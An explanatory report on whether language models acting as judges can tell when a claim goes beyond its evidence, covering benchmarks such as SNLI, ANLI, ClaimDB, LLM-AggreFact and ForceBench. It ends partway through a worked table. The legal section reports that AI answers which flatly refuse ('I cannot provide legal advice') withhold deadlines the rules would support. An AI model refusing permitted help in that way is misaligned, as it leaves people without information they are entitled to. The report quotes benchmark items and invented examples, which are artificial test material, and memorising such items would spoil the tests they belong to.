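# Can AI models reliably judge whether a claim exceeds its evidence?

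## When a claim exceeds its evidence

An overclaim is a claim that is stronger or broader than its evidence warrants. The evidence may be a sentence in a cited article, a table of trial results, a set of documents or the record of an experiment. A writer overclaims by reporting that one thing causes another when the evidence shows only that they occur together, or by reporting a result for patients in general when the trial included only children. Editors, peer reviewers and fact-checkers have long looked for overclaims by hand. Large language models now write many of the summaries, cited answers and research reports that contain overclaims, and developers use other language models to check for them.

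An overclaim can be true. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for scoring exaggeration in research papers, defines overclaiming in its model instructions as wording that goes beyond the paper's own evidence, regardless of whether the claim is factually correct. The subject is difficult largely because people seldom separate evidential support from correctness in ordinary reading.

### Truth, relevance and warrant

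*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of citations in AI-written answers, gives an example in which the claim that Atlantic City currently has nine casinos cites a passage containing the sentence "As of 2019, New Jersey has nine casinos." Three questions about this citation have separate answers.

The claim's factuality, meaning whether it is true, depends on how many casinos Atlantic City has today, which a person could find out without reading the passage. The passage is about the same subject as the claim because it covers casinos in New Jersey, whereas a passage about Nevada would not be. However, the passage does not support the claim as worded, because it supports only a count for 2019 and the claim is about the present.

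Truth and warrant can combine in four ways, and the casinos supply an example of each.

| | The passage warrants the claim | The passage does not warrant the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | "New Jersey had nine casinos in 2019", and it did | "Atlantic City has nine casinos now", and none has opened or closed since 2019 |
| The claim is false | "New Jersey had nine casinos in 2019", but the author of the passage miscounted | "Atlantic City has nine casinos now", but one has since closed |

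Rewording the claim changes whether it exceeds its evidence, while closing a casino changes only whether it is true. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, a theoretical paper on scientific claims, Li (2026) makes the same point formally, writing that the relation between evidence and the claim it licenses is "not a truth relation". A claim may be true before anyone has the evidence to assert it, and researchers may have to withdraw a well-licensed claim when better evidence arrives.

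Many medical claims had good support and turned out false. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, assembled 45,134 clinical claims and labelled them separately for truth and for strength of evidence, where the sources allowed it. Of these claims, 396 have a high evidence grade but are labelled false. All but one are medical reversals, once-standard practices that a later randomised trial overturned. For instance, the World Health Organization advocated storing pesticides in locked boxes in farming areas to prevent self-poisoning. A trial in more than 53,000 households in rural Sri Lanka then found 293 poisonings per 100,000 people with the boxes and 318 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

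Only seven claims in the collection combine weak evidence with a label of "true", including one on statins for preventing a first cardiovascular event in middle-aged adults with risk factors. Neither this count nor the count of reversals is a good guide to how common such combinations are. The reversals received a high grade by default unless the source listed another, and the one entry that Tayebi Arasteh prints in full is a summary of the overturning trial, so "false" fits the abandoned practice better than the printed words. So few claims with weak evidence are labelled "true" because a labeller who has only weak evidence usually cannot tell whether a claim is true, and nearly all the claims with a low grade are therefore labelled "uncertain".

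True but unsupported claims are therefore easiest to find when the evidence is a single passage, as with a citation, and the rest of what people know lies outside it. A checker that looks only for falsehoods, or only for a relevant source, will pass such a claim. But the cited passage still doesn't support the conclusion, and a writer who presents an old count of casinos as current will be wrong as soon as one closes. For this reason, Wang and colleagues told their human annotators to ignore whether a claim was true in the world and judge only what wording the displayed passage supported.

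Checkers also make the reverse mistake of reaching the right verdict from the wrong text. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, separates cases where a system correctly marks a claim as supported but relies on text about a different person or event, or on text that supports only a weaker statement.

### Claim strength and its five axes

Claim strength is how much a claim commits its author to. Wang and colleagues call it "force" and divide it into five axes: causal relation, certainty, scope, time and numerical precision. The examples below follow theirs, shortened in places. In each row, the overclaim keeps the passage's subject and most of its words.

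| Axis | Evidence | Strongest warranted claim | Small overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal relation | Taking sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, in pregnancy is "associated with up to a 40 per cent risk" of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child. | Valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk of up to 40 per cent. | Valproate in pregnancy results in a risk of up to 40 per cent. |
| Certainty | There is "evidence that men may have been more susceptible" to the plague of 1361–1362. | Some evidence suggests that men may have been more susceptible to that plague. | Men were more susceptible to that plague. |
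| Scope | In a trial on prolonged convulsive seizures in children, levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin as a second-line drug. | In children with such seizures, a trial did not find levetiracetam superior. | In patients with such seizures, a trial did not find levetiracetam superior. |
| Time | "As of 2019, New Jersey has nine casinos." | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019. | New Jersey currently has nine casinos. |
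| Numerical precision | Ebola's R0, the average number of people whom one patient infects, "typically sits around 1.5 to 2.0". | Ebola's R0 is typically around 1.5 to 2.0. | Ebola's R0 is 2.0. |

Each of these overclaims drops a limit stated in its passage, but none contradicts the passage. An R0 of 2.0 is within the range, and the causal sentence may well be true, since doctors have long regarded valproate as a cause of harm to the unborn child. In the plague example, the limit is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". In the seizure example, it is the phrase "in children". The step from association to cause is the best known of the five, partly because of research on exaggeration in health press releases.

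Wang and colleagues do not present the list as complete. It leaves out, for example, the authority of the source and claims that draw on several sources. It also applies to individual sentences, so it can miss overstatement that comes from the context around a carefully worded sentence. Li distinguishes the literal claim from the implied one, which a reader takes from a title, a figure or the framing of an abstract, and notes that the evidence may support only the literal claim.

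### Why strength is only a partial order

Claims vary in strength along the five axes, so a single scale cannot rank them all. One claim is at least as strong as another only if it is at least as strong on every axis. Many pairs of claims cannot be ranked because each claim is stronger on a different axis, which makes the ordering a partial order. An overclaim is a claim that exceeds its evidence on at least one axis.

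The evidence in the plague passage supports, at most, the claim that men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362. "Men were more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362" exceeds the evidence in certainty, and "men may be more susceptible to plague" exceeds it in scope. Neither of these two claims is stronger than the other, because the first is more certain and the second is broader. "Men are more susceptible to plague" is stronger than both, because it is as certain as the first and as broad as the second.

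A checker that reports the size of an overclaim as one number has to weigh lost certainty against added scope, which the partial order does not do. *RIGOURATE* uses such a number, from 0 for no exaggeration to 1 for major exaggeration. Li accepts a single score for audits but warns against treating it as a general theory of evidence, since the score depends on the weights used in a given field. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their benchmark by comparing only pairs of claims that share a proposition and differ mainly on one axis.

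The same gap in the ordering affects the repair of an overclaim. Li describes the repair as a search: take all the claims no stronger than the original, keep those that the evidence licenses, and return the ones that no other claim in the remaining set exceeds. In symbols, with $C$ the original claim, $\downarrow C$ the claims no stronger than it and $L(E)$ the claims that evidence $E$ licenses, the result is

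$$\mathrm{Max}(\downarrow C \cap L(E)).$$

A claim that exceeds its evidence may have more than one correct rewording. Suppose someone writes that a drug prevents seizures in all patients, and the evidence is a randomised trial in children and a survey of patients of every age. The trial supports "the drug prevents seizures in children", which is the stronger claim about cause. The survey supports "patients who take the drug have fewer seizures", which covers more patients. A writer can give both if there is room. Otherwise, Li leaves the choice to the conventions of the field and the purpose of the report. A human or AI reviewer who expects only one correct rewording will sometimes mark a good one wrong.

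### Warrant in Toulmin and in law

The word "warrant" has an older technical use, from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin objected to the idea that every serious argument reduces to premises and a conclusion in formal logic. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Toulmin's best-known example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers as data that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, in this case that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Statutes back the rule, and exceptions can defeat it, for instance if Harry's parents were aliens or he has become an American. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier, so the conclusion is that Harry is *presumably* a British subject.

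For Toulmin, a warrant is a rule of inference. In this report, the word means what the evidence entitles someone to assert, including how strongly and how broadly. In Harry's case that is the whole qualified sentence, and dropping "presumably" would overstate the certainty. Recent AI papers use the word in both ways and in others. *WarrantScore* (2026), which assesses how well peer reviewers substantiate their comments, uses it much as Toulmin does, for text that a language model generates to link a claim to its evidence. In *The Warrant Gap*, a warrant is supporting text quoted word for word from the sources.

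Toulmin's view that the standards for a good argument depend on its field carries over unchanged. A taxonomy supports the inference from "whale" to "mammal", and statutes support the one from "born in Bermuda" to "British subject". Li makes a similar point about research. A proof that a trusted formal checker accepts can justify a theorem without replication, while a result in cell cultures does not justify a claim about treating patients.

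In *Position*, a paper on the errors of legal AI systems, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose that whether a legal claim is warranted depends on both the authority cited and the legal context. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply in the jurisdiction, and be current on the date in question. It must also have the legal status that the answer gives it, so an answer cannot present a dissenting opinion as binding law.

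Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the department is a federal agency, and Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when an agency is a party. The same answer and citation would have been warranted if the opponent had been a private company. A checker that compares the answer only with the cited rule therefore lacks the information that a different rule applies when the opponent is a federal agency.

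A real legal source can also fail to support a claim because it is out of date or comes from the wrong jurisdiction. An answer written in 2026 might apply the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs*. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a California trial order cited as controlling law in a British Columbia housing dispute.

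To test the scheme, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short answers to six prompts by hand and labelled the 42 pairs of claim and authority they contained. They designed the answers to pass checks on whether a source exists and is on topic, so the exercise shows that a claim can pass those checks and still be unwarranted, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real systems. Flat refusals also did badly, because an answer like "I cannot provide legal advice" overclaims nothing but withholds a deadline that the rules would have warranted. They answer the objection that lawyers disagree too much for reliable labels by saying that annotators should record unsettled law as unsettled, and that a system overclaims when it presents a contested argument as settled. That is a fair answer for open questions of law, but annotators must still agree on which questions are open.

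### What an AI judge does

An AI judge is a language model that grades, labels or compares texts. A developer prompts it with instructions, the text to assess and, for overclaims, the evidence. Its verdict is usually a label, a score or a preference between two texts, with or without the option of a tie. Wang and colleagues have judges choose among the labels "fully supported", "partially supported", "unsupported", "contradicted" and "irrelevant", then convert the choice to 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for the rest. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge returns a whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematics, preferences are central to collecting comparisons for training, while grading against a rubric requires a separate score for each answer.

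Whatever form the verdict takes, the judge's instructions affect what it looks for. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, asks for a rating of "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". A true, clearly written claim could do well on all three even if it exceeds its evidence. Wang and colleagues also tell their judges to use only the cited passage and no outside knowledge. Without that instruction, a judge that knows the number of casinos in Atlantic City could approve the claim based on its own knowledge, regardless of the passage's date.

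## What entailment and fact-checking benchmarks measure

Researchers tested whether software can tell what a text supports long before they used language models as judges. In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a text and a sentence called the hypothesis, then decides whether the text entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Fact-checking datasets have a similar scheme, with a claim instead of a hypothesis and "not enough information" instead of "neutral".

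Evidence never entails a claim that exceeds it, so a perfect entailment judge would catch every overclaim. Existing judges make mistakes, and a benchmark score counts only the mistakes they make on that benchmark's items. The label "neutral" covers both claims that slightly overstate a text and claims that the text does not address. If most of a dataset's neutral items are of the second kind, a model can score well and still miss nearly all small overclaims. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on how the dataset's builders obtained its negative items (claims the text does not support) and on which of those items models get wrong.

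### Logical entailment and what a reader would infer

In logic, a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis cannot be false while the text is true. An early public competition on recognising entailment, run by the European research network PASCAL, used a looser standard. Its *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) defines entailment by what people would typically infer from a text, given ordinary background knowledge. Annotators marked an inference as true if it was very probable, even if not certain. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the wording that became standard: a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis "is most likely true".

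One text in the 2005 dataset mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The PASCAL organisers noted that he could in theory have been wounded in 1993 and died the next year, but they labelled the pair as true. This standard suits a search engine, which would return very little if it required logical certainty, but it also accepts some overclaims. If a text says that a drug probably works, a reader will infer that the drug most likely works, so by this definition the text entails the flat statement "the drug works". The organisers also told annotators to ignore tense, because the text and the hypothesis might come from documents of different dates. Under that rule, a 2019 count of casinos could support a present-tense claim about casinos.

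*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it. The paper rejects logical entailment as the standard because anyone would infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris", even though the inference isn't logically valid, since Paris could have belonged to another country. It also rejects probability as the standard. If a text says only that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, a reader may justifiably infer that he *probably* lost, but not that he lost, because someone wins and the text doesn't rule out that it was John.

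That is close to warrant as defined earlier, and it differs from the 2005 standard when readers commonly make unjustified inferences. For example, many people who read that two things occur together will infer that one causes the other. The causal claim may count as entailed if entailment is whatever readers typically infer, but not if the inference must be justified.

The 2005 dataset also had few borderline cases. The organisers discarded the pairs on which two annotators disagreed, about 20 per cent of the total, and one organiser then removed a further 13 per cent that seemed controversial. This left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing. Discarding disputed pairs makes the benchmark cleaner, but those pairs are likely to include small overclaims.

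### One passage under five schemes

Suppose a passage reads: "In a 2021 survey at one hospital, nurses who worked nights were more likely to report back pain than nurses who worked days." The table shows how to label five hypotheses about this passage under each scheme's rules. The last column is for attribution tests, which check only whether a source supports a claim.

| Hypothesis | Logical entailment | 2005 challenge | NLI | Fact-checking | Attribution |
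|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a 2021 survey, night nurses at one hospital were more likely than day nurses to report back pain. | Yes | True | Entailment | Supported | Attributable |
| Some night nurses at the hospital had back pain in 2021. | No | True | Entailment | Supported | Attributable |
| Night work gives nurses back pain. | No | False | Neutral | Not enough information | Not attributable |
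| The hospital pays night nurses more than day nurses. | No | False | Neutral | Not enough information | Not attributable |
| In the survey, day nurses were more likely than night nurses to report back pain. | No | False | Contradiction | Refuted | Not attributable |

The claim that some night nurses had back pain fails the logical test only because every nurse who reported pain might have been mistaken or lying. An annotator using any of the other schemes would almost certainly accept the claim.

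"Night work gives nurses back pain" overclaims because it turns an association into a cause and extends one hospital's survey to nurses in general. Every scheme gives it the same label as the claim about pay, which a model can reject just by noticing that the passage never mentions money. To reject the causal claim, a model has to distinguish "more likely to report" from "gives" in a sentence that otherwise repeats the passage's vocabulary. A benchmark full of claims like the one about pay would mostly test the easier skill.

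### Hypotheses written to order

SNLI, the Stanford dataset that made it practical to train neural networks on the task, contains 570,152 sentence pairs. To collect them, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The instructions included examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field": "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

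The caption about puppies exceeds its evidence by adding a stick that the text doesn't mention, and a model can answer "neutral" by noticing the addition. Overclaims in research summaries often leave out a qualifier instead, such as "may" or "in children". Photo captions contain few such qualifiers. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes SNLI's texts as having almost no temporal or modal content ("modal" meaning words such as "may" and "must"). A high score on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model notices overclaims about certainty or time.

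MultiNLI (2018) covers a wider range of texts than SNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of NLI as a test for language models, says it was built in much the same way but from nine sources of written and spoken American English. *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022) gives its size as 433,000 pairs. The texts give a writer more to overstate, but the workers still invented hypotheses to fit a label, so nothing ensured that the neutral ones were close to the text.

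In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) set out to collect harder items over three rounds. In each round, a worker saw a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis, which an NLI model then tried to label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it chose a different label, other workers checked that the target label was right. Before each new round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the results. The dataset has 162,865 training items and 3,200 test items, and every test item is one that a model got wrong.

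Some of these items are overclaims. One passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. It reuses the passage's words but broadens the claim, and the model labelled it as entailed. The official label is "contradiction", though one of the three people who checked it chose "neutral".

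RoBERTa, a leading model of the time, scored 92.6 per cent on SNLI after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, but 31.1 per cent on Adversarial NLI, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Adding the adversarial data and a fact-checking dataset to its training raised its Adversarial NLI score to 53.7 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the workers had chosen the test items for fooling models of this kind, but it shows that a model could do very well on SNLI without being able to handle fine detail. The 2026 study of atomic propositions found a similar contrast when it replaced the texts with graphs of simple facts, which tend to lose dates, numbers and comparisons. Scores fell by 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 on Adversarial NLI.

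### Guessing the label without the text

According to Nie and colleagues, research published in 2018 showed that models could exploit patterns in the hypotheses themselves, which was another reason to distrust the early scores. The test is to train a model on only the hypotheses and their labels, with the text hidden, and see whether it beats chance. If it does, some of the labels can be predicted without comparing a claim with its evidence.

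SNLI's instructions suggest how such patterns arise. The true example uses a general word, "animals", the possible one adds a purpose, and the false one replaces running with sitting. Workers who write hundreds of captions will reuse the same few devices, and Bowman and colleagues had to warn some workers against using one sentence for many photos. A model trained on such data could learn that vague sentences are usually entailed and specific ones are usually neutral. That rule would work on much of the dataset but fail in real use, where strong evidence warrants a strong and specific claim.

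Later datasets have reduced the fault. Nie and colleagues report that models trained on hypotheses alone do poorly on their test sets. They also reserved some writers' work for testing, so that models could not use habits learned from those writers' other items. RoBERTa scored 49.7 per cent on the reserved writers' items, against 53.7 per cent on the whole test set. Part of that gap may be because it had learned the other writers' style in training.

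VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset from 2021, uses revisions of Wikipedia articles to pair a claim with two nearly identical passages, only one of which supports it. Because the claim is the same both times, a model cannot infer the label from its wording alone. A test for overclaims can instead keep the passage fixed and strengthen the claim, as the paired tests described later do.

### When the evidence is silent

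FEVER, published in 2018, established the usual form of a fact-checking benchmark. It pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia, which may support the claim, refute it or provide too little information. SciFact does the same with scientific claims and paper abstracts. A SciFact claim counts as lacking evidence if annotators marked no sentence in the abstract as supporting or contradicting it, as with 284 of the 732 training claims that come with a single abstract.

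When there are only three labels, none obviously fits an abstract that supports a weaker version of the claim. Suppose the claim is that a drug prevents seizures, and the abstract reports that it did so in mice. One annotator might label this as support and another as insufficient evidence. Wang and colleagues gave their judges the label "partially supported" for such cases.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, November 2026) tested small models on 2,035 claims from SciFact and from CliniFact, a dataset of claims about clinical research. Each model received the five most relevant sentences from the source. Three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters identified between 80 and 96 per cent of the claims that lacked enough evidence, while a model trained specifically for NLI identified 5 per cent.

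Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring rule. The NLI model rated one sentence at a time, assigning probabilities to "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". The rule ignored "neutral" and compared only the other two, so one supporting sentence among four irrelevant ones could decide the verdict. For one claim, 97 per cent of the probability was on "neutral", but the system answered "support" because entailment had slightly more of the remaining 3 per cent than contradiction. In 61.5 per cent of the NLI model's errors on these claims, "neutral" had more than 90 per cent of the probability, which means the model had rated the evidence as inconclusive and the rule discarded that rating.

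The language models' high figures also need careful interpretation. Qwen3 8B identified 96 per cent of the claims that lacked enough evidence, but it also wrongly labelled a third of the supported claims as lacking it. Every claim without enough evidence came from CliniFact and every contradicted claim came from SciFact, so differences between the datasets could explain part of the results.

### ClaimDB

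*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three labels to evidence that no model can read in full. Each claim comes with one of 80 real databases, averaging 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens. To check a claim, a model has to write database queries and interpret the results. GPT-5 generated the claims from questions with known answers, and a panel of three other models removed about 14 per cent as faulty. The final benchmark has 53,368 claims: 12,855 entailed, 16,529 contradicted and 23,984 with not enough information.

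The last group contains three kinds of claim. For example, a database of California schools can show which five cities have the lowest enrolment. GPT-5 used this answer to produce a claim about something the database does not record, that most families in the town of Hyampom choose homeschooling. It also produced a counterfactual claim, that Pinecrest would have left the bottom five if it had opened a new campus in 2020, and a subjective claim, that Emigrant Gap has the "most nurturing" learning environment of four towns on the list.

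Claims far from the database's subject would be too easy, so Theologitis and colleagues used a measure of similarity in meaning to keep only the closest quarter of the counterfactual claims and the closest quarter of those about unrecorded matters. For a database of Chicago crimes, this favours a claim that crimes in one district disproportionately involve tourists over a claim that the district's police commander has a law degree.

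This brings the claims closer to the data in topic, but an overclaim is a slightly stronger version of something the data do show, and none of the three claims about California schools fits that description. An overclaim from the same data might be that these five cities have always had the lowest enrolment, when the data cover only one point in time. ClaimDB mainly tests whether a model can tell when the data don't address a claim.

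Even on that task, 17 of the 30 models had an accuracy below 55 per cent on a balanced test set of about 1,000 claims.

| Model | Accuracy | Entailed claims found | Contradicted claims found | "Not enough information" claims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |
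| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.6% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 98.2% |

Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, labelled almost every claim "not enough information", so it found nearly all the claims that belonged in that category. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never used the label when the data settled the matter, but they often gave a firm verdict when the data did not. For someone worried about overclaims, the serious error is labelling a claim "entailed" when there is not enough information. GPT-5 mini was right in 87.5 per cent of the cases where it answered "entailed". The proprietary models in the test were small, inexpensive versions, and larger ones may well do better.

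Theologitis and colleagues also ran GPT-5 mini without access to the databases. Its accuracy fell to 36.7 per cent, close to chance, so the model was not simply recalling the answers. This is a weaker check than the hypothesis-only experiments, in which researchers trained a model on the claims and labels. A trained model could probably learn that claims beginning "If Pinecrest had opened" are labelled "not enough information".

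### Attribution tests and the errors that models miss

Attribution tests start from text that someone wants to check, such as an AI-written summary or a cited answer. In an influential 2023 framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the test is whether a statement holds *according to* its source. AttributionBench (2024) pools existing datasets of this kind. Most such tests have only two labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), for example, labels both contradicted and merely unsupported claims "not attributable".

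The largest current comparison is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets with human labels. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a commercial checking system on the benchmark's 29,320 test claims, of which 22,832 are supported and 6,488 are not. Most of the unsupported claims are errors that language models made while summarising or answering questions, rather than claims written to fit a label, so they are a better sample of what a checker will handle in use.

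Hobbs and Hinson also report results for two models in their system, Readers A and B. Both are "decision models", which answer typed questions with probabilities instead of text. Each reader catches about two-thirds of the unsupported claims on average across the 11 datasets, but the rate varies widely. The table shows some of these rates alongside results from a label check by Seo and colleagues, who took about 50 unsupported claims from each dataset, corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items.

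| Dataset | Claims come from | Unsupported claims caught by Readers A and B | Unsupported claims in Seo and colleagues' sample, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 37%, 33% | 47, then 21 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of dialogue | 47%, 43% | 50, then 31 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 51%, 57% | 50, then 29 |
| RAGTruth | Text generated from retrieved sources | 79%, 83% | 50, then 43 |
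| REVEAL | Steps in a chain of reasoning | 81%, 84% | 50, then 42 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Text written by language models | 84%, 89% | 50, then 46 |

The readers did worst on AggreFact-CNN, where a typical unsupported summary is mostly right but has one wrong detail. The complete system caught 33 of the dataset's 57 unsupported claims, and Reader A caught 21. The errors that only the system found were mostly two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or the name of a writer the article never mentions. In eight of the 15 cases that the system got right and Reader A got wrong, it did so by checking the summary one sentence at a time. The system's advantage should be treated with caution because Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it, and AI agents, not people, sorted the errors. But the contrast between datasets is just as clear in the readers' own results.

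This supports the worry that models catch claims with little basis in the source but miss near negatives, which differ from the source in one detail. But the last column suggests that some of these apparent misses were correct verdicts on mislabelled claims. More than half of the "unsupported" news summaries in the sample lost that label when Seo and colleagues examined them. In the five datasets where Reader A caught the smallest share of unsupported claims, between 21 and 35 of the roughly 50 remained after correction, compared with between 41 and 49 in the other six.

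Part of this pattern comes from the method. Seo and colleagues used language models to find suspicious labels, and people then examined only those items, so a dataset yields more suspect labels when models accept many of the claims it labels "unsupported". But people still had to agree that a label was wrong before changing it, so the method cannot explain the whole pattern. Claims close to their evidence are probably hard for both models and annotators, which makes a benchmark least reliable for the claims that matter most here. In one of the paper's categories of ambiguity, for example, a document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. Whether that is fair rounding or an overclaim about precision depends on how the number is used.

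### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Correcting the labels changes the scores substantially. Seo and colleagues tested 12 general models and a specialised checker, MiniCheck, on 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including LLM-AggreFact's 11 and SciFact. They found that 6.7 per cent of the labels were wrong and 9.1 per cent of the items were ambiguous. OpenAI's o1 model scored 72.7 out of 100 before the correction and 85.4 after it. With nine worked examples in its prompt, it reached 88.7, the best result. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine systems compared before and after the correction. These figures do not apply to the full datasets, because Seo and colleagues had already removed about 42 per cent of the items as too vague to verify.

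In November 2026, the best published average on LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard was 79.45, from a model called nimble-v4-max, and Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51 for their system. These scores are balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, averaged over the 11 datasets with equal weight. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them moves the overall average by about 0.08 points, more than the gap between the two systems. A general-purpose frontier model, used alone on about a tenth of the claims, scored 79.63. The systems' scores may be similar partly because of errors in the labels, which cause some correct verdicts to be marked wrong.

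Current scores on the older NLI datasets are harder to find because developers now usually report general reasoning benchmarks instead, as *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that models trained on an NLI dataset generally match people on unseen items from the same dataset but do much worse on different data. Its evidence comes from older models such as BERT and Llama 2, so this conclusion is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

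LLM-AggreFact remains the most informative of these tests for overclaims, since its errors are real and its results are recent. But its labels do not record how far a claim goes beyond its document, or in what way. So a checker that catches 77 per cent of the unsupported claims, as Hobbs and Hinson's does on average, could be catching nearly every invented fact but very few missing hedges.

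## Testing a judge with pairs of weaker and stronger claims

A tester can check whether a judge notices a missing hedge by showing it the same passage twice, once with a claim that keeps the hedge and once with a claim that drops it. If both claims get the same score, the judge has missed the difference, however well it does on other benchmarks. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues built ForceBench, a benchmark of such pairs. The earlier examples of the five axes all come from ForceBench.

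The design relies on Li's general rule that evidence that supports a strong claim also supports weaker versions of it. A judge's score should therefore never rise as a claim gets stronger, and it should fall once the claim goes beyond what the evidence supports. Each ForceBench pair has one claim within that limit and one beyond it. The tester only has to decide which claim should score higher, not what score each deserves. This avoids many disputes, because people and models differ in how much context they require before calling a claim "supported".

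*RIGOURATE* tests the same idea in a small case study that strengthens the wording of claims from one machine-learning paper and leaves the evidence unchanged. A claim to "formally prove" a result received an exaggeration score of 0.85 out of 1.

### From 433 candidates to 198 pairs

Wang and colleagues started from cited answers in existing datasets, including AttributionBench, and kept passages with a visible limit, such as a date, a range or a named group of patients. For each passage they drafted a warranted claim and an overclaim, which gave 433 candidate pairs. Two research assistants reviewed every pair independently and mostly agreed. They marked the shortest span of text that determined what the passage supports, then checked both claims against it. The assistants could see which claim was the proposed overclaim, which may have made them more likely to accept it as one.

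The review removed 150 candidates. In some, the passage supported the stronger claim or did not support the weaker one. Others changed two axes at once or added a new fact, which a judge could spot as easily as the stick in SNLI's caption about puppies.

Of the 283 accepted pairs, Wang and colleagues set aside 52 because too many were about causal relation. They picked 200 of the rest for testing, spread across the axes and the source datasets, and a last check removed two whose overclaims added facts. The final 198 pairs have 39 or 40 for each axis. The assistants also graded how misleading each overclaim was, rating 32 as subtle, 155 as clear and 11 as severe.

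### Violation rate and force sensitivity

ForceBench has two measures. For pair $i$, let $w_i$ be the score that a judge gives the warranted claim and $o_i$ the score that it gives the overclaim. With $N$ pairs,

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[o_i \ge w_i], \qquad \text{force sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - o_i).$$

The expression $\mathbf{1}[o_i \ge w_i]$ equals 1 if the overclaim scores at least as high as the warranted claim, and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is the share of pairs that the judge fails to put in the right order, and force sensitivity is the average gap between the two scores. A better judge has a lower violation rate and a higher force sensitivity.

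An invented passage reads, "In a 2022 survey of Welsh farms, hives near sprayed fields lost 30 to 40 per cent of their bees, more than other hives did. The spray may have weakened the bees' immune systems." A hypothetical judge scores four pairs of claims about it as follows, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

| Warranted claim | Overclaim | $w$ | $o$ | Gap | Violation? |
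|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the survey, hives near sprayed fields lost more bees than other hives. | In the survey, spraying made hives lose more bees. | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| The spray may have weakened the bees' immune systems. | The spray weakened the bees' immune systems. | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| In the survey, hives near sprayed fields lost 30 to 40 per cent of their bees. | In the survey, hives near sprayed fields lost 40 per cent of their bees. | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes (tie) |
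| On the Welsh farms surveyed, hives near sprayed fields lost more bees. | On farms in general, hives near sprayed fields lose more bees. | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes (reversal) |

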